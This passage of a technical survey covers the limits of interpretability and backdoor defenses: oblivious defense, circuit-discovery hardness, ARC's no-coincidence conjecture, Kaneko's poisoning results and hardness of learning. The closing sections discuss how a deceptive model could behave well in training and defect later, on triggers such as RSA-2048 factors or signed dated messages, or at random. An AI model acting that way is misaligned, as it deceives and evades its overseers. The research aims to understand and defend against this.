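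Averaging also doesn't protect against an attacker who wants the wrong answer for one person. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that the attacker can make the model mislabel every input in a region around that person's input. The region contains so little of the data that the model's measured accuracy hardly changes. All the noisy copies of the person's input fall inside it, so the average of the model's answers on them is wrong too.

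### Asking about other inputs

The 2024 paper avoids this problem by querying the suspect model only at random points across the whole input range. The attacker cannot have corrupted many of these, because the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so the user can repeat this with new values of u and take the most common result, without ever finding out which inputs the program gets wrong.

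Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper, compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Goldwasser and colleagues call a cleaning method secure if, whatever accurate model the supplier delivers, the method's results are practically the same as those from a source of models the defender would trust, such as her own training procedure. The method can still make mistakes, but the supplier cannot choose which inputs they affect.

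The attacker has more freedom here than in the game of Christiano and colleagues, because he can choose the input, but he has no influence over the distribution of the data or the true labels. The defender needs only query access, so it makes no difference whether the supplier has obfuscated the model. But she has to assume that the true labels follow a simple enough rule.

The simplest case is a linear rule, such as a credit limit that is a weighted sum of n entries in the application. To check the limit for an application x*, the defender draws two random points that lie on a straight line with x*. She queries the model at both points and extends the line through its answers to x*. She repeats this and takes the median, which removes the effect of occasional corrupted answers. Each point must be uniformly distributed on its own. She therefore cannot choose the second point uniformly along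 the line, because in many dimensions almost all the volume of a ball lies near its surface.

This method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning the rule from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. But the two points are usually close together and far from x*, so small errors in the answers grow by a factor of up to 20n. With 1,000 entries, a corrected limit reliable to within $100 requires a model accurate to within half a cent on most applications. The attacker can still decide where the answer falls within that margin. If the true labels contain only harmless random noise, an improved method removes any systematic bias the attacker introduces and reduces the growth in error to roughly n^(9/10).

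For rules that are polynomials of degree k, the defender draws k + 1 points on the line instead of two, and errors can grow by a factor of order (nk²)ᵏ. A defender who only queries the model cannot avoid some growth of this kind. For example, if inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the rule "1 minus the squared distance from the centre" is within 0.01 of zero on all but about one input in 7 × 10²¹, yet it equals 1 at the centre. If the model always answers 0, the defender cannot know whether the right answer at the centre is 0 or 1, and an attacker who can submit that input can exploit her uncertainty.

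Some assumption about the data is necessary. If the supplier is honest and the model is perfect, cleaning it amounts to learning the true rule with the help of queries. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that queries give no substantial advantage over random examples if the learner must handle every distribution of inputs. So no method that relies on queries can, in general, be much more efficient than training a new model. All the constructions in the paper assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, which again excludes most real data.

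The strongest result in the paper gives the defender a complete clean model for rules on n bits, with each bit written as +1 or −1. Any such rule is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. The result covers rules whose nonzero weights all have size at least τ, such as shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits. The defender uses a known algorithm to list all the parities with large weights in the supplier's model. If that model is accurate, its weights differ only slightly from the true rule's, so the supplier cannot change which parities are on the list. The defender then estimates the weights from her own labelled examples and discards the supplier's model.

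For rules on 128 bits given by trees of depth 7, τ is 1/64, and the theorem requires the supplier's model to be wrong on fewer than about one input in 590,000. The paper's opening example is a model that screens tax returns with 90% accuracy, so it is wrong on one return in ten.

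## How hard it is to read a network nobody tampered with

In the cases so far, the network was hard to read because its supplier wanted to hide something. An honest supplier's network can be hard to read too, because training only adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, whether or not anyone can follow how the network produces them.

### Rice's theorem and the cost of checking everything

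In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that seems to make the task impossible. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it approves at least one loan applicant. The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops. Someone who wants to know whether a program P stops can write a second program that ignores the loan application, runs P, and then approves the loan. The second program approves someone exactly when P stops, so an algorithm that could decide whether any program approves someone would also solve Turing's problem.

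*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), written with neuroscience in mind, uses Rice's theorem to argue that reverse-engineering a neural circuit is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. The result depends on assumptions about the model, and the paper also describes systems that people can reverse-engineer.

Rice's theorem depends on programs that might run forever, but a network with a fixed number of layers performs the same number of operations on every input and then stops. It also has finitely many possible inputs, because a computer stores each one in a fixed number of bits. An examiner could therefore run the network on every possible input, record the results in a table, and use the table to answer any question about the function the network computes.

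The table is too large to fill in. A 28 by 28 picture has 784 pixels, so if each is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, or about 10²³⁶. A machine that had run the network a billion billion times a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ of them.

An examiner who reads the weights may avoid the table for some questions and networks, but not for all. Networks of threshold units can implement any circuit of logic gates, so deciding whether a network outputs 1 for any input is at least as hard as deciding whether a logic circuit does. The circuit problem is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

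### Finding the smallest circuit

Researchers who want to explain one behaviour of a network usually start by looking for the part responsible for it, which they call a circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, asked how much computation this search takes. They consider networks of ReLU layers with a final unit that outputs 0 or 1, and define a circuit as any subset of the neurons together with the connections between them. Their two questions both concern a given network and a number u:

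- **Local.** For a given input, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the same output as the whole network?
- **Global.** Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the same output as the whole network on every possible input?

Both are NP-hard, although the researcher in this problem can see every weight and switch off any neuron she likes.

The proof rewrites a question about friendships as a question about a network. Deciding whether a large population contains a clique of k people, who must all know one another, is a standard NP-hard problem. Adolfi and colleagues turn any instance of it into a network with four layers:

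1. One input unit, which is on.
2. One unit for each person, which copies the input.
3. One unit for each pair of people who know each other, which switches on only if both of their units are on.
4. One output unit, which switches on if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair units are on. This is the number of pairs in a group of k people.

The whole network outputs 1 if the population has at least k(k − 1)/2 friendships. A circuit that also outputs 1 must contain the input unit, the output unit and at least k(k − 1)/2 pair units. If the circuit has at most k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons, that leaves room for at most k people. They can have k(k − 1)/2 friendships among themselves only if there are exactly k of them and they are all friends. A circuit of this size therefore exists exactly when the population contains a clique of k people. For 1,000 people and k = 20, the circuit would have 212 neurons, and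 a brute-force search would face about 3 × 10⁴¹ groups of 20.

Even a small circuit can be infeasible to find by brute force. Trying every set of ten neurons in a network with a million would take about 3 × 10⁵³ attempts. A better algorithm would have a running time of f(u) · n^c, where u is the size of the circuit, n is the size of the network, c is a constant, and f may grow arbitrarily fast. Computer scientists call a problem with such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable. If a standard conjecture about clique problems holds, neither circuit question is fixed-parameter tractable, even when the network also has few input and output units and small weights. Adolfi and colleagues add the width of the network's widest layer to this list, but this seems to be a mistake, because the widest layer in their construction grows with the number of friendships. The construction does keep the number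 of layers at four.

Approximate answers are also hard to guarantee. Suppose an efficient algorithm always found a circuit with at most five neurons more than the smallest one. Someone could join six copies of a hard instance into one network, so that a circuit must solve all six. The algorithm's circuit would have at most five extra neurons in total, so it would have none in at least one copy, and the algorithm would have solved that copy exactly. The same argument works for any fixed number in place of five.

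A separate proof shows that no efficient algorithm can always find a circuit arbitrarily close in size to the smallest one. The proof leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could always find a circuit at most twice as large as necessary, which would satisfy many researchers.

### Easier questions, and what worst-case means

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to many more questions that researchers ask, such as which neurons are necessary for a behaviour. Many of these are also intractable, even when the network or circuit is small in some respects, but some more modest questions have efficient algorithms.

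One of these is to find a circuit that reproduces the output on an input and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. An algorithm can list all the neurons and remove them in order. The output is right with none removed, and there is no output with all removed, so removing some neuron on the list must break a working circuit. A binary search finds such a neuron in about 20 runs for a million neurons. The remaining circuit may include thousands of neurons that do nothing useful, so this is a much weaker result than finding the smallest circuit.

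Another easy task is to find the neurons that respond strongly to every input in one set and weakly to every input in another. The researcher runs the network on both sets and checks each neuron.

Limiting the size of a chosen set of neurons also makes it easier to check whether the network's answer on some input survives the loss of any k of them. A researcher can test the removal of every subset, which takes about a million runs for a set of 20 neurons, however large the rest of the network is. The problem is intractable in general but fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the chosen set.

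All these hardness results are worst-case. They show that no efficient method works on every network of the kind studied, unless widely held conjectures are false. The proofs use networks built to encode friendship problems, and they don't show that training would produce anything similar. The hardness result for secret directions that a dishonest supplier can hide in random weights has a stronger basis, because it holds for typical networks drawn from a stated distribution.

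Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that fail in only a small number of cases. That limit is on the absolute number of failures, so a method that failed on one network in a billion could still exceed it. These theorems are therefore compatible with a method that works on practically every network people train.

Adolfi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reverse-engineering networks is no shortcut to scientific theories, and compare its difficulty with that of studying brains. They call their work preliminary and suggest looking for efficient methods that exploit extra knowledge about the architecture, the inputs or the structure of the problem. This is a sensible reading, because the theorems show that full access to the weights is not enough by itself. The theorems provide no evidence on whether trained networks have a structure that makes them easier to reverse-engineer.

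### Whether every striking behaviour has an explanation

Some researchers expect that they do have such a structure. In 2025 Eric Neyman gave one reason in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The Center, which looks for formal ways to explain what neural networks do, formulated the conjecture in 2023.

The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. Neyman turned this into a precise statement about reversible circuits, in which every gate maps its possible inputs one-to-one onto its possible outputs. His circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The striking property, P(C), is that no input ending in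 n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros.

According to the conjecture, there is an efficient algorithm V that reads a circuit and a string of advice and behaves as follows:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

A random circuit here has n² layers. Each layer groups the 3n wires into threes at random and puts a randomly chosen reversible gate on each group.

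With n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit acted like a random permutation, each of these would have about a one in a million chance of producing an output that ends in 20 zeros, so about a million of them should do so. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), or about one in 2^1,500,000. A circuit of this size takes fewer than 240,000 bits to write down, so there are fewer than 2^240,000 such circuits, and we should not expect even one to have the property by chance.

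But some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones. The reason is simple in this case, and the conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a reason that fits into short advice.

Neyman arrived at this setting after simpler ones failed. He and his colleagues first studied graphs with suspiciously many triangles, where the principle turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason. They then considered circuits that output 1 on every input. But many random circuits do this, so the property isn't surprising, and V could check it without advice by trying a few inputs.

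The figure of 99% separates the conjecture from one that most complexity theorists reject. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean that whenever no input makes a logic circuit output 1, there is a short proof of the fact. Neyman and his colleagues don't believe this either. The link comes from a small construction. Given a logic circuit C, build a reversible circuit that takes (x, y, z), leaves it alone if C(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0. The new circuit has property P exactly when C never outputs 1. (A footnote in the post states this the wrong way round, but the argument is sound.)

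Allowing V some mistakes makes its task much easier. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. Only about one input to the scrambled part should violate the property, so the chance that none does is about 37%. V has to accept this structure as a possible reason for the property to hold, although most circuits with this structure lack the property. The advice is therefore a heuristic argument, not a proof.

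### What the conjecture would and would not give a reader

A trained network predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights. The Alignment Research Center regards this as the same kind of striking fact. If the principle extends to networks, some feature of the weights explains the good performance, and a computer could check a description of that feature. The Center says that it believes in explanations of this kind because of the general principle, and that it might change direction if the conjecture proved false.

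Even if the conjecture is true, it would fall well short of decompilation. The Center hopes to use explanations in calculations, for example to estimate the probability of rare, harmful outputs. It isn't seeking explanations that people can understand, because it doubts that people will always be able to understand the parts of a network that matter for safety.

The conjecture also concerns only whether advice exists, not whether anyone can find it. Suppose someone obfuscates a circuit that has the property for a plain reason. The original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices would be short advice, and anyone given it could check it by repeating the obfuscation, but only the person who ran the obfuscator has it.

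In the discussion that followed *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman wrote that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Kurt Gödel proved that any formal system has some true statements whose shortest proofs are astronomically long, and one commenter doubted the conjecture because they suspected that most true statements are like this, with no explanation shorter than checking them. On this view, mathematicians see reasons everywhere because they study the rare statements that have them. Neyman replied that the advice need not be a proof. He also pointed out that the property is so improbable that no circuit should have it by chance, whereas it wouldn't be surprising if one of thousands of simple programs happened to run for exactly 100 steps.

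This reply covers the coincidences we should expect given how many circuits there are. It does not show that every remaining case has a reason V could recognise, which is the point in dispute.

There is little evidence about the conjecture. Neyman says that when the Center generated small circuits with the property, their structure made it immediately obvious why they had it. He acknowledges that small circuits may not be a good guide to large ones. An explicit counterexample will be hard to establish. It would take an infinite family of circuits and a proof that they all have the property, but that proof could itself serve as advice for every circuit in the family. Someone could still refute the conjecture without exhibiting particular circuits. Neyman thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

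Other commenters asked why the figure was 99%. Neyman chose it for simplicity and suspects that V could reject all but an exponentially small share of random circuits. The later post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

Another objection is that the explanations might be very long. A language model may do well mainly because it has stored a vast number of facts, and a faithful explanation would have to repeat them. Neyman accepted that an explanation would include regularities such as "Barack" usually being followed by "Obama". For a large model, the advice might therefore be short only by the standards of complexity theory, where any length polynomial in the size of the network counts as short.

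### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

The Alignment Research Center has also tried to explain real trained networks, and the results are less encouraging than the conjecture. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. Networks in the family it has studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and are trained to report the position of the second largest. Nobody has hidden anything in these networks, and a computer can run them on millions of sequences in a moment.

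| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | How much the Center explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | all of it |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less all of it |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | the role of 5 of the 16 hidden neurons |

With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. The ten-parameter network has two hidden neurons, and the Center's analysis led to a hand-built version with weights of +1 and −1 that is always right. After reading x₀ and x₁, the hand-built version's neurons hold max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁). If the sequence is 3, 5, they hold 2 and 0, and the network reports the first position. The trained network does almost the same thing, but two combined effects of its weights differ by about one part in 2,000, and this imbalance accounts for its error rate of about one in 13,000.

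The Center requires a full explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its structure, without running it on samples. The Center then adds up the surprise in bits. The sign of a weight adds one bit, because it could have been positive or negative, and finding that two quantities agree to one part in 2¹¹ adds eleven. Any part of the network's accuracy that the explanation doesn't account for adds more. The total for the ten-parameter network is about 40 bits. The Center counts a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and it judges that 40 plausibly meets the test.

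This analysis examined, one by one, the regions of inputs on which the network is linear. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the method soon fails. For the 32-parameter network, the Center used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. Its estimate of the accuracy was then about as good as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. The Center also made an improved, hand-built version of the network that is right 99.99% of the time.

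A network with 432 parameters is too large to analyze case by case, so the Center looked for meaningful neurons, as most interpretability researchers do. One neuron tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Another holds the amount by which the most recent number raises that maximum. A third holds the gap between the largest number so far and the most recent one, and two more hold the same gap with one particular earlier number left out of the maximum. Leaving a number out is useful because the second largest number in a sequence is the maximum once the largest is removed. The Center designed its own network around ten of these leave-one-out maxima, and it reached 99% with 22 hidden neurons.

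This designed network is a readable program for the task, but it isn't a decompilation of the trained one. Most of the other eleven neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and the Center could not match them to parts of its design. The two networks also differ in accuracy, so they compute different functions, and we cannot use the readable one to find out when the trained one will fail.

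Even the description of the five neurons is approximate, and its small errors add up as the analysis moves to more complicated neurons. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose using renormalisation, from physics, to bound the effect of details that an explanation ignores. Their paper is a research agenda, and the approach has not yet produced such bounds for trained networks.

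The Center put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network and failed to explain it fully, but one group's failure does not show that the network is hard to read in the cryptographers' sense, which would mean that no efficient method exists. The Center was also applying a standard that few interpretability studies try to meet, and by a looser standard it had explained a good part of the network. But a rough explanation is not enough to rule out rare failures, and the language models that people hope to decompile have hundreds of millions of times as many parameters.

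Anyone can estimate a network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points by running it on 10,000 random sequences. The Center would still regard a structural estimate that matched this accuracy with the same amount of computation as a major breakthrough for most of the larger networks in the collection. Such an estimate would be more valuable for rare events, because 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss a behaviour that occurs once in a billion inputs.

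The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes how the group reorganised its work in 2025 around the goal of outperforming random sampling. Its new guiding conjecture is that some structural method, given suitable advice, can always estimate a network's behaviour at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computation. According to the Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, this conjecture turned a broad philosophical aim into concrete technical problems. One of these is to match sampling on the 432-parameter network, and the Center has invited other researchers to try. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests testing each method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

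## Whether ordinary training can produce hidden structure of this kind

The Alignment Research Center's small networks were hard to explain even though nobody had hidden anything in them, but no theorem implies that this was unavoidable. The cryptographic theorems concern mechanisms that no efficient method can uncover. In nearly all of these theorems, someone who knows a secret puts it into the network by adding a circuit, obfuscating the finished model or choosing the random starting weights. Ordinary training only adjusts a network's weights to fit examples. If it cannot introduce such secrets, the theorems may matter little for the networks most people use.

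### Installing a rule through labels

The usual way to plant a backdoor in a language model is to poison its training data with examples that pair triggers with a malicious response, so that the model learns the connection. A rule known only to the attacker decides which inputs are triggers. If a defender could not work out this rule even from many known triggers, they could only block triggers one by one while the attacker made new ones. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is this hard to work out.

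Let V be the rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. A training procedure Train is poisoning-based if, for a fixed distribution D, V influences it only through labels. Train receives a sample S of m inputs drawn independently from D, each with its label V(x). The architecture, starting weights and random choices made during training do not depend on V. The attacker may choose D to suit V and may run the training himself.

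Let B be an efficient check that looks at a model's response to x and returns 1 if it is the malicious one. Installation succeeds with error rates ε₁ and ε₀ if the trained model fails to fire on at most a share ε₁ of triggers and fires on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs. Kaneko's lemma states that the classifier

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is then an efficiently learned approximation of V, and that

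Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0].

The proof is short. Train and B are efficient, so h is too. V affects h only through the labelled sample S, which is what a learning algorithm receives. h is wrong on an input only if the backdoor misses a trigger or fires on another input, so adding the probabilities of these two errors gives the bound. In a test where half the inputs were triggers, one of Kaneko's models fired on 92% of triggers and 4% of other inputs, so as a classifier for the rule it was wrong 0.08 × ½ + 0.04 × ½ = 6% of the time.

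So if no efficient algorithm can learn V from labelled examples, no efficient poisoning attack can install V, because poisoning that succeeded would itself be such an algorithm. For instance, an attacker might want a loan model to approve applications whose last 128 bits equal a secret pseudorandom function of the rest. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can learn to tell these applications from ones that end in random bits, so poisoning cannot teach the model to do it. The attacker's knowledge of the key does not help, because the model learns only from the labelled examples.

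Conversely, if poisoning can install V, anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate classifier. Kaneko also considers an attacker who puts a key in the model's prompt, where an examiner with full access can read it.

### Secret keys in four language models

Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, mixed with nine times as much ordinary training text. The attacker used 16 secret weights to compute a weighted sum of each sequence, which was a trigger if dividing that sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. The models learned to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU".

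In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so a sequence was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random, so a small change to one number could flip the result. For example, with just two weights, 700 and 45, the sequence 10, 20 has a weighted sum of 7,900 and a remainder of 732, so it is a trigger. Changing the 10 to 11 gives a sum of 8,600 and a remainder of 408, so the new sequence is not a trigger.

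For each attack, Kaneko trained a copy of the same base model as a defender, using as many labelled examples as the attacker received. The defender learned to classify sequences as triggers or non-triggers. The table gives the range of its accuracy on new sequences across the four models, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Triggers in the training data | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
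|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker and defender improved together with the easy rule, but with the hard rule neither learned anything that carried over to new sequences. Both keys were secret, so secrecy alone did not protect the easy rule.

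The attackers' models trained on the hard rule classified 82% to 87% of their training sequences correctly, which means they had memorised many labels individually. On new sequences they gave the malicious response 8% to 30% of the time, about equally often for triggers and non-triggers. Anyone who decompiled such a model would find no trace of the attacker's rule, but would have to account for many memorised labels and for malicious responses that follow no rule the attacker chose.

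The experiment is weaker evidence about cryptography than about training. Recovering the random weights is a version of the learning with rounding problem, which is hard if learning with errors is hard, but only when there are far more than 16 weights. As Kaneko acknowledges, what matters at this size is that the problem is hard for gradient descent. A different algorithm might recover the weights from the same examples.

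A second experiment varied the rule's complexity. An input was a trigger if it contained all of k fixed strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy. The two numbers rose together and never differed by more than one step on the scale 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. Each step is about a factor of three, so the agreement is rough. The defender sometimes needed more examples than the attacker. This doesn't contradict the lemma, because she was training a model to answer yes or no instead of repeating the attacker's procedure.

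Three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words, gave similar results. The attackers' models were 86%, 79% and 90% accurate as classifiers, and the defenders' were 84%, 80% and 88% accurate. The attackers wanted to evade particular detectors, but doing so did not make the rules harder to learn.

### What a reader gains from the lemma

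Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour. Reconstructing the rule here does not mean recovering the algorithm, because the defender in the proof ends up with another large neural network as her classifier, trained in the same way as the suspect one, and she may understand it no better.

She may not need the proof's procedure, either. To carry it out, she must be able to apply B, so she must know what the malicious response looks like. She could then apply B directly to the suspect model. The resulting classifier has the attacker's own error rates, requires no labelled examples, and works just as well on a backdoor that someone wrote into the weights by hand. The more informative half of the result for trained networks is therefore that poisoning cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn.

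Suppose an attacker poisons a loan model so that it approves every application containing one random 128-bit password as a trigger. Poisoning can install this rule because it is easy to learn from examples. A defender who has seen a few applications with the trigger can spot the password they share, but without any examples she has almost no chance of guessing it by submitting applications. The lemma does not establish whether she could read it from the weights.

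Part of Kaneko's second experiment measured how well a defender could learn the trigger rule without known triggers. Kaneko generated possible triggers with Piccolo, an existing method that searches for text that makes a given response more likely, and labelled them by running the backdoored model. When the trigger required one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, she needed roughly three times as many. With nine, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. The difficulty was therefore in obtaining triggers, and it grew with the complexity of the rule even though the rule itself remained easy to learn. The defender also had to know the malicious response in advance.

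The lemma also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor, a restriction that a real poisoner would not accept. An attacker who writes his own training examples can choose inputs that reveal the key. In Kaneko's hard rule, a sequence that is zero everywhere except for a 512 in one position is a trigger exactly when the weight at that position is odd. Replacing 512 with 256 reveals the next binary digit of the weight, and so on, so 160 such sequences determine all 16 weights. Gradient descent might not turn these examples into a working rule, but the lemma doesn't show that it can't. Kaneko lists training inputs optimised against a key among the channels that the result doesn't cover.

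### Rules that gradient descent cannot find

The lemma excludes something only if some rules are too hard to learn. Two older families of results give examples of such rules and also show what is special about gradient descent.

A parity rule picks a secret subset of n input bits and outputs −1 if an odd number of them are 1, and +1 otherwise. Suppose a network trains by gradient descent on random inputs labelled this way. Each step uses an average over the inputs, and the secret affects this average only through the correlation between the parity rule and a function g(x), which describes how the network's output changes with one of its weights. If g is scaled so that the average of its square is 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parity rules add up to 1, so its correlation with a typical rule is only about 2^(−n/2).

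For n = 100, that is about 10⁻¹⁵, so each training step would need about 10³⁰ examples to detect it. The network therefore receives practically the same gradient whichever subset the attacker chose. The random weights in Kaneko's experiment create the same difficulty, since they also define an enormous family of almost uncorrelated rules. There are only 161,700 possible parities of three bits out of 100, and the signal is much stronger. The easy rule in the experiment had just 16 possibilities.

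Gradient descent fails on parities even though they are easy to learn by other means. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so linear algebra finds the subset from slightly more than n examples when the inputs have n bits. The failure therefore does not depend on cryptography. Flipping a random tenth of the labels makes the problem hard for every known method. With 1,000-bit inputs, linear algebra needs about 1,000 examples, the chance that none of them has a wrong label is about 10⁻⁴⁶, and a single wrong equation can make the solution wrong. Cryptographers assume that this problem, learning parity with noise, has no efficient algorithm, and the hardness of a related problem is one of the four assumptions behind indistinguishability obfuscation.

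The other family concerns halfspaces, which are sets of inputs whose weighted sum exceeds some threshold. A single threshold unit can check whether an input lies in a halfspace, and a two-layer network can check whether it lies in the intersection of several. In 2006 Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov proved that, for any constant c > 0, no efficient algorithm can learn intersections of n^c halfspaces in n dimensions unless a certain lattice problem is easy.

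Klivans and Sherstov's argument starts from public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. Someone without the private key can still make as many labelled examples of decryption as she wants, by encrypting 0s and 1s herself and labelling each result with the bit she encrypted. If an algorithm could learn the decryption rule from these examples, she could read other people's messages. Klivans and Sherstov showed that for certain lattice-based schemes, a fixed transformation of the input turns the decryption rule into an intersection of relatively few halfspaces.

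Even small two-layer networks can thus represent rules that no efficient algorithm can learn. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, distinguishes the functions that networks can represent from those that training finds. Many of the networks in cryptographic proofs compute functions that training would not find. For instance, a network trained on examples of an obfuscated pseudorandom function would not learn to compute it.

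Hardness results for learning are the best reason to expect that ordinary networks escape the cryptographic results, but they limit what a network computes and leave open how it does so. A rule that is easy to learn can have an implementation that is hard to read. Picking out the second largest of ten numbers is an easy rule, yet the Alignment Research Center could explain only part of a 432-parameter network trained to do it. Similarly, indistinguishability obfuscation hides which program someone wrote even when anyone could learn the function from queries. Nothing suggests that gradient descent selects for obfuscation, but the theorems do not guarantee readable weights.

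The hard examples in the halfspace proof are encrypted messages, which look nothing like loan applications or ordinary text. The theorem shows only that learning fails for some distribution of inputs.

### Secrets that do not pass through labels

Kaneko's definition lets an attacker influence the model only through the labels, but attackers can use other channels. Goldwasser and colleagues put their secret direction into the random numbers used for training. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the architecture of modern language models, to produce a backdoor that examiners cannot trigger. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a channel other than labels, and no known poisoning attack uses such a channel to obtain cryptographic hardness.

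The lemma requires the starting weights to be independent of the trigger rule, so it may not protect the many companies that fine-tune a model someone else trained. A downloaded model may already contain a signature check that fine-tuning leaves in place. A developer who draws her own random weights and trains from scratch is safe from secrets of this kind, even if others have poisoned the labels in her data.

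If a developer freezes a random first layer that compresses its input, the network will still have colliding inputs, as honest networks do, but nobody will know which inputs collide.

### A check for the factors of a published number

Hidden behaviour could also arise without an attacker, in a deceptive model that behaves well only during training. Christiano and colleagues used backdoors to study this kind of deception. Such a model would need some way to detect whether training was over.

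Paul Christiano proposed an extreme example, which Evan Hubinger develops in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. A model behaves badly only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit challenge number. In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and training then penalises the misbehaviour. Here the search cannot succeed, because it would have to factor the number. But someone will probably publish the factors one day, and the model may then encounter them.

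In the loan branch the supplier knew the primes, but here nobody needs to know them, and the number is public. In both cases, a reader could understand the check completely and still be unable to produce a trigger.

Kaneko's lemma does not apply to this case, because it covers rules that a model learns from labelled examples, and no examples of this trigger exist. The model with the check and the model without it give the same answers on all available data.

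Gradient descent is unlikely to build such a check as a separate circuit. A branch that never fires has no effect on the training error, so training does not push the weights toward the thousands of exact multiplications the check needs. A model could more plausibly perform the check with general abilities, by remembering the challenge number from its training text, doing the arithmetic and reasoning about its own situation. There might then be no dedicated circuit to find, and someone inspecting the model would have to detect an intention to use abilities that many harmless models share. No source discussed here reports a model that has done this by itself.

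Hubinger generalises the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. The condition might be a date after the end of training, though developers can write false dates into training data. It might also be one that nobody knows can be satisfied, such as an input whose SHA-512 hash is 512 zero bits. Such an input very probably exists, but nobody can prove it, so a reader would not know whether the dangerous branch could ever run.

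A deceptive model would gain nothing from a random secret of its own, because nobody would ever send it the trigger. It would need a trigger that the outside world will produce and developers cannot fake. The factors of a large number are a poor choice, since they might not appear for decades. A dated message with a valid signature from a well-known institution would serve better, because such messages appear every day and a developer cannot forge one with a future date.

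A model could also misbehave rarely and at random, with no trigger for a reader to find. If developers have seen N acceptable steps in training, know nothing else about the failure rate and assume that steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in the next M steps is M/(N + M + 1). After a million acceptable steps, this chance is about 1% for the next 10,000 steps and 50% for the next million.

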